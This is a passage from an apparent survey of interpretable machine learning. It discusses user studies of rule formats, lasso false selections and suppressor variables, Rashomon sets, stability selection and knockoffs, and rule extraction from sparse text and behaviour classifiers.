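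Wang (2017) found something similar in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, which tested five methods. Wang's method, MARS, allows several values in one condition, as in "state is California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon AND marital status is married or divorced". With one value per condition, this rule would take eight rules. Seventy undergraduates on a machine learning course took the test as an online quiz, and 66 passed a screening question about rules. They used a model from each method to predict whether two people would default on credit card payments.

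| Method | Average conditions | Average features |
|---|---|---|
| MARS | 10 | 5 |
| Scalable Bayesian rule lists | 15 | 10 |
| Bayesian rule sets | 17 | 8 |
| RIPPER | 23 | 12 |
| CBA, an older method based on association rules | 35 | 6 |

The students answered fastest with MARS and took more than twice as long with RIPPER and CBA. These times fit the sizes of the models, but accuracy doesn't, since students made the most mistakes with the rule lists, which were the second shortest models. Wang suggests this is because the lists' rules are joined by "else if", while the other methods' rules have no order.

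Only 66 students took part, each with two cases per model. Wang had helped develop the two methods with the highest accuracy, MARS and Bayesian rule sets. Lakkaraju and colleagues were also testing a kind of model they had proposed.

Studies comparing other formats haven't found one that is consistently best. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, compared formats for credit scoring. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their outcomes, and were more accurate with them than with the alternatives. But an earlier study of games found that people preferred trees to tables, and Slack and colleagues cite another study in which people rated trees as more understandable than rules. The best format probably depends on what people need to look up.

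### Short rules and plausible rules

People may be able to follow a rule without finding it convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim study this in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), using five crowdsourcing experiments with pairs of machine-learned rules, typically a shorter and a longer one. They relate a rule's plausibility to its complexity and to the importance of the features it mentions.

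These two influences can conflict. In the message filter, "link AND prize AND unknown sender" has one more condition than it needs. Yet someone might find it more convincing than "link AND prize", because it sounds more like a typical scam. A penalty on length would remove "unknown sender", even though that condition may make the rule more believable.

Other research partly supports longer explanations. Lage and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable, and one in which people understood a recommendation system better when its explanations were more complete. They also cite evidence from psychology that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable.

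A plausible rule can still be wrong. One of Wang's models predicts that a teenager will become delinquent if they answer "all of them" or "not sure", or don't answer, when asked how many of their friends have hit or threatened someone without reason. Wang finds it intuitive that these responses belong together, because people avoid questions that make them uncomfortable. But Wang came up with this explanation after seeing the rule, and a different grouping might have seemed just as sensible.

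### Where Lipton and Rudin disagree

These experiments are relevant to a dispute about whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) traces one side to a 2007 review by Kotsiantis, which described decision trees, rule learners and naive Bayes as naturally easy to interpret and neural networks as very hard. Lipton denies that any type of model is interpretable by nature, so he considers some compact networks more interpretable than very large linear models.

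Lipton also argues that a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of a neural network that works on nearly raw data. Such features make each weight harder to interpret. He grants that linear models have a better record in studying the natural world, but knows of no theoretical reason for this.

Rudin is more concerned with which models people should build. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and says that a smooth trade-off is unusual when the features are meaningful. She thinks belief in the trade-off has led many researchers not to try building readable models. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her colleagues add that most methods predict about equally well on tabular data. They recommend interpretable models for high-stakes decisions wherever possible, though Rudin allows that some of these decisions might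 require a black box.

Rudin could accept Lipton's point about huge linear models and reply that nobody should rely on one when a short model predicts as well. It is harder to say how often such a short model exists, and Wang's results are mixed. MARS predicted credit card default with 82% accuracy, against 83% for XGBoost, which combines many trees. On census data about income, MARS reached only 80% with an average of 14 conditions, against 87% for XGBoost. RIPPER reached 84% but needed 67 conditions.

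The experiments with readers don't settle Lipton's claim, because none of them compared a large linear model with a compact network. Slack and colleagues came closest, but both their models were small. Their results match Barceló and colleagues' conclusion that linear models are easier than networks, at least for the question about a changed input. The theory gives no clear ranking of trees and linear models, but people found trees much easier.

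The experiments also don't show that readable models lead to better decisions. Rudin's case for such models depends more on whether someone can find a model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants were worse at finding errors when they saw the weights, but the researchers' own use of the bathroom weight supports her case.

### Beyond the sizes tested

The table gives the largest models in the four experiments with details of their size.

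| Experiment | People analysed | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | about 3,800 | 8 weights and a constant |
| Slack and colleagues | 930 | 5 inputs |
| Lage and colleagues | 367 | 10 lines with 5 items in each outcome |
| Wang | 66 | 35 conditions on average |

None of these experiments tested people on a model with hundreds of terms or established a size at which rules become unreadable. On this evidence, the limit of 50 literals that Soegeng and colleagues use is a convention. If each extra line kept adding a little over a second, a reader would need five or six minutes per case for the 322 rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from their promoter network. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the ten lines Lage and colleagues tested and assumes the reader doesn't get tired or lose their place.

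A program could find the matching rule for the reader, but that wouldn't help with checking the whole set for faults.

Calculation by hand is a poor way to test larger models. Slack and colleagues had planned to include a model with ten inputs, but dropped it because people took so long in the pilot studies. Jia, Miratrix and colleagues (2014), in *Concise comparative summaries (CCS) of large text corpora with a human experiment*, gave readers an easier task. They trained sparse classifiers to recognise news text on a given topic, and used the phrases that the classifiers selected as a summary of what the news said about it. After surveying human readers, they concluded that the lasso works well for this purpose if one first rescales the phrase counts. Such a list can be useful even when the classifier chose from a very large number of phrases, because readers don't have to add up any weights.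 They can learn from it what the articles are about, but still can't tell how the classifier would label a particular one.

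## Whether the selected features are the right ones

A lasso may pick fifteen phrases out of a hundred thousand, then pick different ones when trained on a slightly different sample. For example, if we train a message filter twice, the first version may give points to "prize" and the second to "prizes". Each list accurately describes its own filter, so we can use it to explain why that filter blocked a message. But we can't tell from the list alone whether its words distinguish unwanted messages in general, and this gets harder to determine as the number of candidate features grows relative to the number of examples.

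### Matches by chance

A correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a sample of n examples, an irrelevant feature usually has a small correlation with the label, typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.03 for 1,000 examples. But a selection method looks for the largest correlation among many. With p irrelevant features that are unrelated to each other, the largest is about

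√(2 ln(p) / n)

For a million features and 1,000 examples, this comes to 0.17. A finer approximation in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives 0.16. If half of all messages are unwanted and half contain a certain word, a correlation of 0.16 means that the word occurs in 58% of unwanted messages and 42% of legitimate ones. For a word chosen in advance, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a million, but the largest gap among a million irrelevant words is typically about that size.

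Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand features to a million raises the largest chance correlation by only about 40%. Halving that correlation requires four times as many examples.

Combinations of features fit by chance even better. In a simulation with 60 examples, *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) found that a weighted sum of four irrelevant features, picked from 800 or 6,400, could correlate very highly with an unrelated quantity. Fan and colleagues calculated how well the best few of many irrelevant features would fit, and applied this benchmark to real data. They used the lasso to predict the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements of gene activity. It selected 25 measurements, and after refitting, the predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values, which was no better than the benchmark for irrelevant measurements. Only a model with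 three measurements beat the level that irrelevant measurements reach 10% of the time. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) extends the benchmark to a family of models that includes logistic regression.

Testing on new examples can show that a whole model fits only by chance, but it is less useful for telling real features from false ones within a model that predicts well. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) demonstrated this with data on vitamin production in 115 samples of a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes as features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann left six genes unchanged and shuffled the values of the rest across the samples, which broke any real link with vitamin production. The lasso model that predicted best in cross-validation still included 14 of the shuffled genes. Cross-validation selects models by how well they predict, and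 a few useless features with small weights do little harm to predictions.

### Stand-ins for the relevant features

The L1 penalty selects almost arbitrarily between near-duplicate features, so a handful of training messages may decide whether "prize" or "prizes" gets the points. This does little harm, because a reader would draw much the same conclusion from either word. It is more misleading if the lasso selects a feature that adds nothing once the relevant ones are in the model.

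For linear regression, there is a precise condition for when this happens. Zhao and Yu named it the irrepresentable condition in 2006. Given enough examples, and leaving aside borderline cases, the lasso can reliably find exactly the relevant features only if every irrelevant feature k satisfies

|sign(β_S)ᵀ (X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹ X_SᵀX_k| < 1

S is the set of relevant features, X_S holds their values in the training data, and X_k holds the values of an irrelevant feature k. The term sign(β_S) lists +1 or −1 for each relevant feature, matching the sign of its true weight. The rest of the formula gives the least-squares weights for predicting feature k from the relevant features. We reverse the sign of each least-squares weight whose feature has a negative true weight, then add them all up. The total must lie between −1 and 1.

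Suppose only "link" and "prize" matter, both make a message more likely to be unwanted, and the two are uncorrelated. "Claim" adds no information beyond these two, but has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. A weight of 1 on "claim" can partly replace a weight of 0.6 on each of the other two, which adds 1 to the penalty and removes 1.2. The lasso therefore gives "claim" some weight, and adding more examples doesn't change this. With correlations of 0.4, the total would be 0.8 and the condition would hold.

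When more features are relevant, smaller correlations can break the condition. With ten uncorrelated relevant features that all have positive weights, an irrelevant feature breaks it if its correlation with each of them is just over 0.1. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) gives this kind of restriction as the reason the lasso tends to select many irrelevant features when there are many candidates.

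Nobody can check the condition directly on real data, because it depends on which features are relevant. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) describes a stricter version that covers every combination of signs, but checking it still requires knowing the set S. The condition also protects only against selecting irrelevant features. Finding all the relevant ones requires their weights to be large enough as well. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) therefore recommends using the lasso to narrow the candidates to a small set, then making the final choice in a second step.

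### False selections on the lasso path

*False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) shows that the lasso mixes relevant and irrelevant features even when the features are unrelated and the relevant ones have strong effects. The lasso path is the series of models we get by lowering λ from a value so high that no feature is selected. Features enter one after another, and ideally all the relevant ones would enter first.

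Su and colleagues simulated 1,010 examples with 1,000 independent features, of which 200 were relevant and had large, equal weights. On average, only 32 relevant features entered the model before the first irrelevant one. By the time all 200 were in the model, about 35 of the selected features, or 15%, were irrelevant. Ranking the features by their ordinary least-squares weights would almost certainly have put all 200 relevant ones first, but this works only because there were more examples than features.

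Their theorem applies as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. It assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that a fixed share of them, however small, is relevant. For any given share of relevant features found, there is a limit on how rare false selections can be. With a probability that approaches 1, no choice of λ can make them rarer than this limit, even a choice made after looking at the results. The theorem doesn't cover values of λ close to zero. The same limit applies when the data contain no noise.

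The L1 penalty selects some irrelevant features because it shrinks the weights of relevant ones. If it reduces a weight from 3.0 to 2.5, a sixth of that feature's effect remains unexplained. When this happens to hundreds of relevant features, the sum of their unexplained effects behaves like noise, and some irrelevant features match it by chance. Su and colleagues prove that an L0 penalty, which avoids this shrinking, can separate relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly under the same assumptions, provided the relevant features have equal and sufficiently large effects.

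The theorem doesn't cover cases in which the share of relevant features shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. According to earlier theory, the lasso can select features perfectly in such cases if the effects are strong and there are more than about 2k ln(p) examples, where k of the p features are relevant. Su and colleagues tried a case just above that limit, with 18 relevant features out of 1,000 and 250 examples. When the lasso had found all 18, an average of 13% of its selections were false, or about three features. So the problem also occurs in short models. They add that logistic regression with an L1 penalty has the same problem, though their theorem is about linear regression.

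### Large weights on unrelated features

A feature can also be correctly weighted and still have no relation to the label. For example, a filter might count exclamation marks. Unwanted messages contain two more than their sender normally uses, but some senders normally use three. The filter's inputs are the number of marks in the message (feature 1) and the sender's usual number (feature 2).

| Message | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 1 − feature 2 |
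|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, restrained sender | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unwanted, exuberant sender | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Legitimate, restrained sender | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legitimate, exuberant sender | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1, the filter classifies all four messages correctly. Feature 1 alone can't do this, because the legitimate message from the exuberant sender has more marks than the unwanted one from the restrained sender. Feature 2 takes the same values in both classes, so it has no correlation with the label. Yet its weight is as large in magnitude as feature 1's, because it removes the part of feature 1 that is unrelated to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

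Haufe and colleagues warned about suppressors in brain imaging in 2014. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the general form of the example. If feature 1 is a signal plus a disturbance and feature 2 is the disturbance alone, subtracting feature 2 from feature 1 recovers the signal exactly. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that even the best possible classifier for data of this kind gives the suppressor a non-zero weight, so the weight is not caused by small samples or poor training.

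A reader who sees the weight of −1 may wrongly conclude that exuberant senders send fewer unwanted messages. Another may delete feature 2 because it is unrelated to the label, and the filter will then make more mistakes.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes features that are statistically related to the label from features that influence the model. In the example, both features influence the model, but only feature 1 is related to the label. The paper argues that such cases refute the common view, which it attributes to Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. That conclusion seems too strong. The weight of −1 on feature 2 misleads only a reader who takes it as a fact about senders. It correctly and completely describes how the filter uses the feature, which is what someone looking for faults in the filter needs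 to know.

According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), several popular explanation methods that measure each feature's contribution return the weights when the model is linear, so they also assign importance to suppressors. A simple check is to compare each feature's weight with its correlation with the label. A large weight and a correlation near zero suggest a suppressor, or some other feature that is useful only in combination with others.

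### Many models that predict equally well

Even without suppressors, many different short models may fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible. FasterRisk's pool of alternative scorecards is a sample from such a set.

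Models in the set can disagree about individual cases as well as about features. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) points out that if two models are each wrong on 10% of cases, but never on the same ones, they disagree on 20%. If the models diagnose patients, the diagnosis for anyone in that 20% depends on which of the two equally accurate models the hospital uses.

Large Rashomon sets seem to be common where outcomes are noisy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites proofs of this for specific cases, along with evidence that simple and accurate models tend to exist where the set is large. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses this to argue for readable models. But while a large set of good models makes a short one easier to find, the features in that model are less likely to be special.

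One way to check the selected features is to look at all the good models instead of one. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, from May 2026, does this for sparse linear and logistic regression with a small change to branch and bound. If the best model so far scores 0.12 and the margin is 10%, the solver discards a group of models only if the lower bound on their scores exceeds 0.132. It then keeps every set of features that scores below that limit and counts how often each feature appears.

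In one test, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* used artificial data with 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, in which neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. Only every hundredth feature affected the label. The features that appeared most often in the 1,000 best models were nearly all the right ones, but feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests that they were almost interchangeable. A certificate of optimality does not rule out such a swap, because it proves only that no other set of features fits the training data better, and in a limited sample the wrong neighbour may fit best.

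The solver kept only the best 1,000 models because the full set can be too large to list. If each of a model's 20 features has one near-duplicate, the model has more than a million versions that predict about equally well. Vidal and Ferry note that listing every model quickly becomes intractable, and describe several ways around this. For decision trees, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists models from best to worst, so the user can stop at any point. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) does not guarantee finding every tree, but found essentially all of them in most of its tests. Two other papers limit the search in advance. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) covers all lists up to a fixed length, and *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) builds rule sets only from rules that cover enough training examples.

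We can also learn about the set of good models without listing them all, by finding the lowest and highest importance a feature has in any of them. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) studies feature importance in this way. If the lowest importance of "prize" is zero, at least one good model does not rely on the word. If the lowest importance is high, every good model of that kind relies on it, which is stronger evidence that the word matters than a large weight in a single model. The result holds only for the kind of model and the features considered.

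### Limiting false selections

The methods below are for people who want to trust the list of selected features as a finding. They don't make a filter's weights any easier to read, so someone who only wants to know what a given filter does has no need for them.

Stability selection, from Meinshausen and Bühlmann, repeats the selection on different parts of the data:

1. It draws a random half of the examples.
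2. It runs the lasso on them, lowering λ until q features have entered the model.
3. It repeats this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. It keeps the features that the lasso selected in at least a share π of the runs, such as 90%.

A feature that matches the label by chance in one half of the data will often fail to do so in another, so few such features pass the cut-off. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the expected number of false selections is at most

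q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

for p candidates. With 50 features per run, 100,000 candidates and a cut-off of 90%, this is 2,500 / (0.8 × 100,000), or about 0.03. In other words, fewer than one list in thirty would be expected to contain a false feature.

The bound assumes that the selection does at least as well as random guessing, which is easy to accept, and that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, which means roughly that the lasso is no more likely to pick one than another. Text violates the second assumption, because an irrelevant word that often occurs next to "prize" is much more likely to be selected than one that doesn't. The bound depends heavily on this assumption. Adding 900,000 columns of random numbers to the candidates would lower the bound to 0.003, as long as q stayed the same, but would not keep out the word next to "prize". Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data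 offer no guarantee of exchangeability, but report that the bound held up well in their experiments.

*Variable selection with error control* (2011) describes a variant that uses both halves of each split and doesn't need the two assumptions. However, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains, its bound limits the number of selected features that a single run would be unlikely to pick, rather than the number of false selections. An irrelevant feature that is selected in nearly every run, such as one that stands in well for two relevant features, therefore doesn't count as an error.

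The extra computing time is moderate. If there are more features than examples, 100 runs on half the data take about three times as long as ten-fold cross-validation. A bigger drawback is that the method misses relevant features. With 50 features selected per run and a cut-off of 90% of runs, at most 55 features can reach the cut-off, however many are relevant. And if "prize" is selected in half of the runs and "prizes" in the other half, neither reaches it.

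On the vitamin data, four of the six unshuffled genes stood out from the shuffled ones under stability selection. All six did when Meinshausen and Bühlmann also varied the penalty at random from feature to feature. This variation sometimes penalises a stand-in more heavily than the features it replaces, so the stand-in enters the model less often. They prove that the randomised version can find the right features even when the irrepresentable condition fails, though the result still requires limits on how strongly the features correlate, and the method may miss features with small weights.

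The knockoff method, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, compares each feature with an artificial copy. The copy has the same correlations with the other features but is built without using the label. The method then runs the lasso on the originals and copies together and checks which of each pair enters the model first. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of winning copies indicates how many of the winning originals are false. If 40 originals and 3 copies win clearly, the estimated share of false selections is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%, where the 1 is a safety margin. The method can keep the average share of false selections below a chosen level, even when the features correlate. But it doubles the number of features, and its result can change with the random copies. The original version requires more examples than features. A later version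 removes this limit but requires knowing the features' joint distribution, which researchers usually have to estimate. And if two features are nearly identical, their copies must closely resemble them too, so the method can hardly tell the originals from the copies.

Selecting groups often makes more sense when features are near-duplicates. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often the lasso selects at least one member of a set of related features. "Prize" and "prizes" each appear in half of the runs, but at least one of them appears in every run, so the pair passes any cut-off. The reader then learns that the pair matters but not which word does, which is enough for two forms of the same word. With a group of fifty loosely related words, this may leave out most of what the reader wanted to know. Someone also has to decide which words belong in each group.

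## Text and behaviour data, where many features each matter a little

A classifier that sorts documents by their words may have tens of thousands of features, and one that predicts people's interests from the web pages they visit may have millions. A short set of rules can agree with such a classifier almost always if a few features largely determine its decisions, but even the best short set may do little better than random guessing if thousands of features each contribute a little.

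### What sixteen features can reproduce

Suppose a classifier has 10,000 features, and we want rules that mention only 16 of them. The other 9,984 also move the score, so the rules will sometimes give a different answer from the classifier. How often this happens depends on R², the share of the score's variance (its spread from case to case) that comes from the 16 features. Under assumptions discussed below, the best rules agree with the classifier in this share of cases:

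agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(R)/π

R is the correlation between the full score and the part of it from the 16 features. Agreement is 50% when R is 0 and 100% when R is 1.

If the signal is diffuse, with all 10,000 features having equal weights and varying equally, 16 of them account for 0.16% of the variance. R is then 0.04, and the rules agree with the classifier in 51% of cases. Suppose instead that the signal is concentrated, with weights that fall as 1/rank, so the second-largest is half the largest and the third is a third of it. The top 16 features then account for 96% of the variance, and agreement is 94%. The table shows how many features the rules must use to reach a given level of agreement.

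| Agreement | Share of variance needed | Features needed, equal weights | Features needed, weights of 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 5,000 | 1 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 9,046 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.6% | 9,756 | 25 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 9,991 | 580 |

More rules don't help if they use the same 16 features. The other features are as likely to raise a case's score as to lower it, so the best guess is always the side of the threshold where the 16 features alone put the score.

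The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that the threshold lies at their mean, and that the features are independent. Sums of many small independent contributions roughly follow a bell curve. With weights of 1/rank, the largest feature supplies 61% of the variance, so the curve fits less well. This changes the result only slightly if each feature is a yes/no condition that holds half the time, since agreement is then about 95% instead of the formula's 94%.

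The position of the threshold matters more. If a classifier flags only 4% of cases, a rule that never flags anything agrees with it 96% of the time but doesn't explain how the classifier works.

The assumption that features are independent matters most, because correlated features can stand in for one another. If the 10,000 equally weighted features are independent, a classifier using only 16 of them agrees with the full classifier 51% of the time. Agreement rises to 62% if every pair of features has a correlation of just 0.01, and to 80% if the correlation is 0.1. Words and web pages do correlate, so small weights on thousands of features don't by themselves rule out a short description.

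The limit also applies only to rules that use a few of the original features. A single new feature that counted how many of the 10,000 conditions hold would reproduce the equal-weight classifier exactly. In the same way, "at least 11 of these 21" replaces 352,716 rules for a majority vote.

### Features that are almost always zero

Text and behaviour data are usually sparse, so most features have low coverage. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-based Rule-extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, give an example from a 2013 study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, who predicted personal traits from Facebook likes. The users liked 170 pages on average out of 55,814, or 0.3%. If we pick 16 pages of average popularity, and users like them independently, 95% of users will like none of the 16. We would need nearly 230 such pages for half of the users to like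 at least one. Rules about these pages fall back on the default answer for users who like none of them.

People often summarise a large linear model by listing the features with the largest weights. Kosinski and colleagues similarly listed the pages most closely associated with each trait. The best predictors of high intelligence included "The Colbert Report", "Science" and "Curly Fries". But few users like any one of these pages, so the list explains only a small fraction of the predictions of high intelligence.

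The size of a weight shows how much a feature matters when it is active, but not how often it is active. If the features are independent, a yes/no feature with weight w and coverage p adds w²p(1 − p) to the variance of the score. A weight of 3 on a page that 0.1% of users like adds 0.009. A weight of 0.5 on a page that 20% like adds 0.04, over four times as much, although it would rank far lower in a list sorted by weight size.

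Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, tested two rankings that take coverage into account. Both divide the credit for each positive decision among the features active in that case, then add up each feature's credit over all cases.

For example, the message filter gives 7 points to a message with a link, a prize and urgent wording, 2 more than it needs for a flag. One method, the evidence counterfactual, looks for a smallest set of features whose removal would change the decision. Removing the link alone is enough, since that leaves 4 points. The other method approximates the Shapley value, a way of sharing out winnings that comes from game theory. The exact calculation adds the features in every possible order and credits whichever one brings the total to at least 5. The link does this in four of the six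 orders, and the prize and the urgent wording in one each, so the link gets two thirds of the credit.

Moeyersoms and colleagues applied both methods to a model that selects web users for a luxury retailer's advertisements. Its features are several million web addresses that a user may have visited. Ebay.com ranked 17th by weight but first by the evidence counterfactual, because so many of the selected users had visited it. Its share of the total rose from 0.17% to 7%. The two new rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97 over the top 1,000 features.

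To compare the rankings, the researchers kept only the top features of each, set the others to zero, and counted how many of the selected users still scored above the threshold. For almost any number of features, the new rankings retained about twice as many users as the ranking by weight. This result comes from a single data set. The count also ignores users whom the shortened model would select by mistake, so it doesn't measure fidelity.

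The list by weight includes more luxury brands, such as Dior and Christian Louboutin, and better shows what sets the retailer's likely customers apart. The lists that include coverage better explain why the model selects the users it does. None of the lists shows which combinations of visits are enough for the model to select a user.

### Grouping features before extracting rules

Ramon and colleagues looked for short rules that approximate classifiers of this kind. They used seven behaviour datasets and two text datasets, with between 1,682 and 190,991 features. The classifiers were logistic regressions with an L2 penalty and random forests, so none of them was a sparse linear model. For each classifier, the researchers trained a decision tree with at most five levels to reproduce its predictions. Such a tree gives at most 32 rules with at most five conditions each. The results below are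 for logistic regression.

They grew some trees on the raw features and others on "metafeatures", each of which summarises a group of related features. Experts had already sorted the features into categories for two of the data sets. Otherwise, a program made the groups by matrix factorisation. For Facebook likes, this works as follows:

1. The data form a large table with a row for each user and a column for each page. The program looks for two much smaller tables whose product comes close to the large one. One describes each user by k numbers, and the other links each page to k groups. In the version that worked best, none of these numbers can be negative.
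2. Each page goes into the group to which it has the strongest link.
3. For each user, the program counts the likes in each group and divides by the user's total number of likes. Someone who likes 170 pages, 34 of them in one group, gets a value of 0.2 for that group.
4. The program tries values of k between 10 and 1,000 and keeps the one that gives the highest fidelity on held-out data.

The next table compares the fidelity of the two kinds of rules. The "constant answer" column shows roughly the fidelity of a rule that puts every case in the larger class. We can estimate this from the class sizes because the researchers set each classifier's threshold so that its share of positive answers matched the share in the training data.

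| Data and prediction | Raw features | Constant answer | Rules on raw features | Rules on metafeatures | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films (small), gender | 1,682 | 71% | 72.4% | 75.3% | 100 |
| MovieLens films (large), gender | 3,883 | 72% | 75.5% | 78.9% | 10 |
| Tweets about airlines, sentiment | 5,183 | 84% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 700 |
| Facebook likes, gender | 5,357 | 68% | 75.1% | 81.7% | 70 |
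| Yahoo films, gender | 11,915 | 71% | 77.3% | 80.4% | 100 |
| Supermarket purchases, age | 23,719 | 55% | 68.7% | 69.4% | 10 |
| News posts, topic | 41,356 | 96% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 70 |
| Dating-site ratings, gender | 166,353 | 55% | 77.2% | 94.5% | 10 |
| Flickr pictures, number of comments | 190,991 | 63% | 63.2% | 83.7% | 30 |

Metafeatures gave higher fidelity on eight of the nine data sets. The average gain across all nine was six percentage points, mostly due to the dating site and Flickr, but the median gain was three points.

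Both kinds of rules look weaker when compared with a constant answer. On Flickr, the rules on raw features call nearly every picture unpopular, and they do no better than calling all of them unpopular. The 96% for news posts is hardly better than the result of never choosing the topic, because only 4% of the posts belong to it. On Facebook likes, the rules on metafeatures still disagree with the classifier about nearly one user in five.

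Longer rule sets can imitate a classifier more closely. Ramon and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which closely imitating a text classifier required hundreds of rules.

The dating-site figures should be treated with caution, because at least one of them must be wrong. Ramon and colleagues report that the extracted trees predicted users' gender more accurately than the logistic regression did, and conclude that the larger model is unnecessary here. But one set of rules, based on another kind of matrix factorisation, reportedly agreed with the classifier on 93.1% of cases and was 99.6% accurate, while the classifier was 82.7% accurate. Rules that differ from a classifier on 6.9% of cases can be at most 6.9 percentage points more accurate, and the reported gap is 16.9 points.

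### What the groups gain and hide

Metafeatures have higher coverage than raw features, so a condition on one can sort many more cases. A condition such as "more than 20% of likes are in this group" also counts likes across hundreds or thousands of pages, so a rule that uses it can exceed the limit for rules that use only a few raw features.

This doesn't always make the rules more stable. To measure stability, Ramon and colleagues drew ten random samples from the training data, extracted rules from each, and compared every pair of rule sets. They divided the number of features that both sets used by the number that at least one used. For raw features, this ratio averaged between 6% and 38%, depending on the data. If two trees each test seven features, 6% means they share fewer than one on average.

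With ten groups, the overlap rose to between 65% and 77%. Part of this rise is automatic, because two trees that each use eight of the same ten groups must share at least six. With 70 groups or more, the overlap was between 6% and 19%. The program formed new groups for every sample and treated two groups as the same only if at least 14 of their 20 top features matched, so a change in the groups also counted as a change in the rules. Across all nine data sets, neither kind of rule was significantly more stable.

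Grouping can also hide what the classifier does. Matrix factorisation groups pages that the same people like, regardless of the pages' weights in the classifier. If half the pages in a group raise the score and half lower it, a user's likes in the group may add up to a large positive effect, a large negative one or nothing, but the metafeature treats all three cases alike. A reader of the rule can't tell which pages affected the score.

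Dividing by the total number of likes adds another discrepancy. If the user with 34 likes in a group then likes 170 more pages outside it, the metafeature halves from 0.2 to 0.1, but the points that the 34 likes add to a linear classifier with yes/no features stay the same.

Someone also has to work out what each group means, usually from its top-weighted members. Ramon and colleagues assume the groups are meaningful and leave testing with people to later work. Categories made by experts avoid this problem but may fit the classifier less well. With 50 expert categories for Facebook pages, fidelity was 77.7%, compared with 81.7% for the program's groups. With 18 categories for the larger MovieLens dataset, it was 71.5%, about the same as always giving the same answer.

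### Whether a shorter classifier would do

We could train a shorter classifier instead of explaining a huge one. Rudin expects to lose little accuracy this way when the features are meaningful. Ramon and colleagues say that selecting features makes predictions worse on text and behaviour data, but the benchmark of 41 data sets they cite among their evidence only partly supports this.

In *A Benchmarking Study of Classification Techniques for Behavioral Data*, De Cnudde, Martens and colleagues (2020) compared 11 methods on data sets with 1,682 to about 20 million features. On yes/no features, logistic regression with an L2 penalty had the best average rank, well ahead of a non-linear support vector machine, although the latter had to train on samples of the larger data sets. Linear classifiers are therefore a sensible choice for such data, but the number of features makes them hard to read.

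De Cnudde and colleagues also tested logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Its AUC was lower than the L2 version's on 28 of the 41 data sets, higher on 11, and equal on two. The median gap was only about 0.006, and they report no significant difference. These counts overstate the evidence, because the 41 data sets come from 15 problems, and 18 of them predict different genres from the same film ratings. The researchers chose the penalty strength by accuracy on held-out data, so the L1 models may still have been far too long to read.

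Their learning curves are a more direct test. For these, they ranked the features by how much information each one gives about the class, trained classifiers on the top few, and then added more and more. The results varied with the size of the data:

- On the largest data sets, which concern bank payments, algebra exercises and car advertisements, accuracy kept rising ever more steeply as they added features, even though the best ones came first.
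- On several medium-sized ones, including book ratings and supermarket purchases, it rose at a steady rate.
- On most of the others, it rose quickly and then levelled off, and in some cases the last features made predictions worse.

Learning curves usually show the number of features on a logarithmic scale, where going from 100 features to 1,000 takes up as much space as going from 100,000 to a million. A steady rise therefore means that each further feature helps less than the one before. The shapes of the curves still match the calculation for 10,000 features. On this scale, agreement with the full classifier rises more and more steeply for most of the way if the weights are equal, but quickly levels off if they fall as 1/rank. This suggests that the signal was diffuse in the largest data sets and more concentrated in many of the smaller ones.

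The ranking scored each feature separately, so the top of the list may have contained near-duplicates. A method that selects features jointly might reach the same accuracy with fewer features. The curves are good evidence that a few features aren't enough for the largest data sets, but they don't show the smallest number that would be enough.
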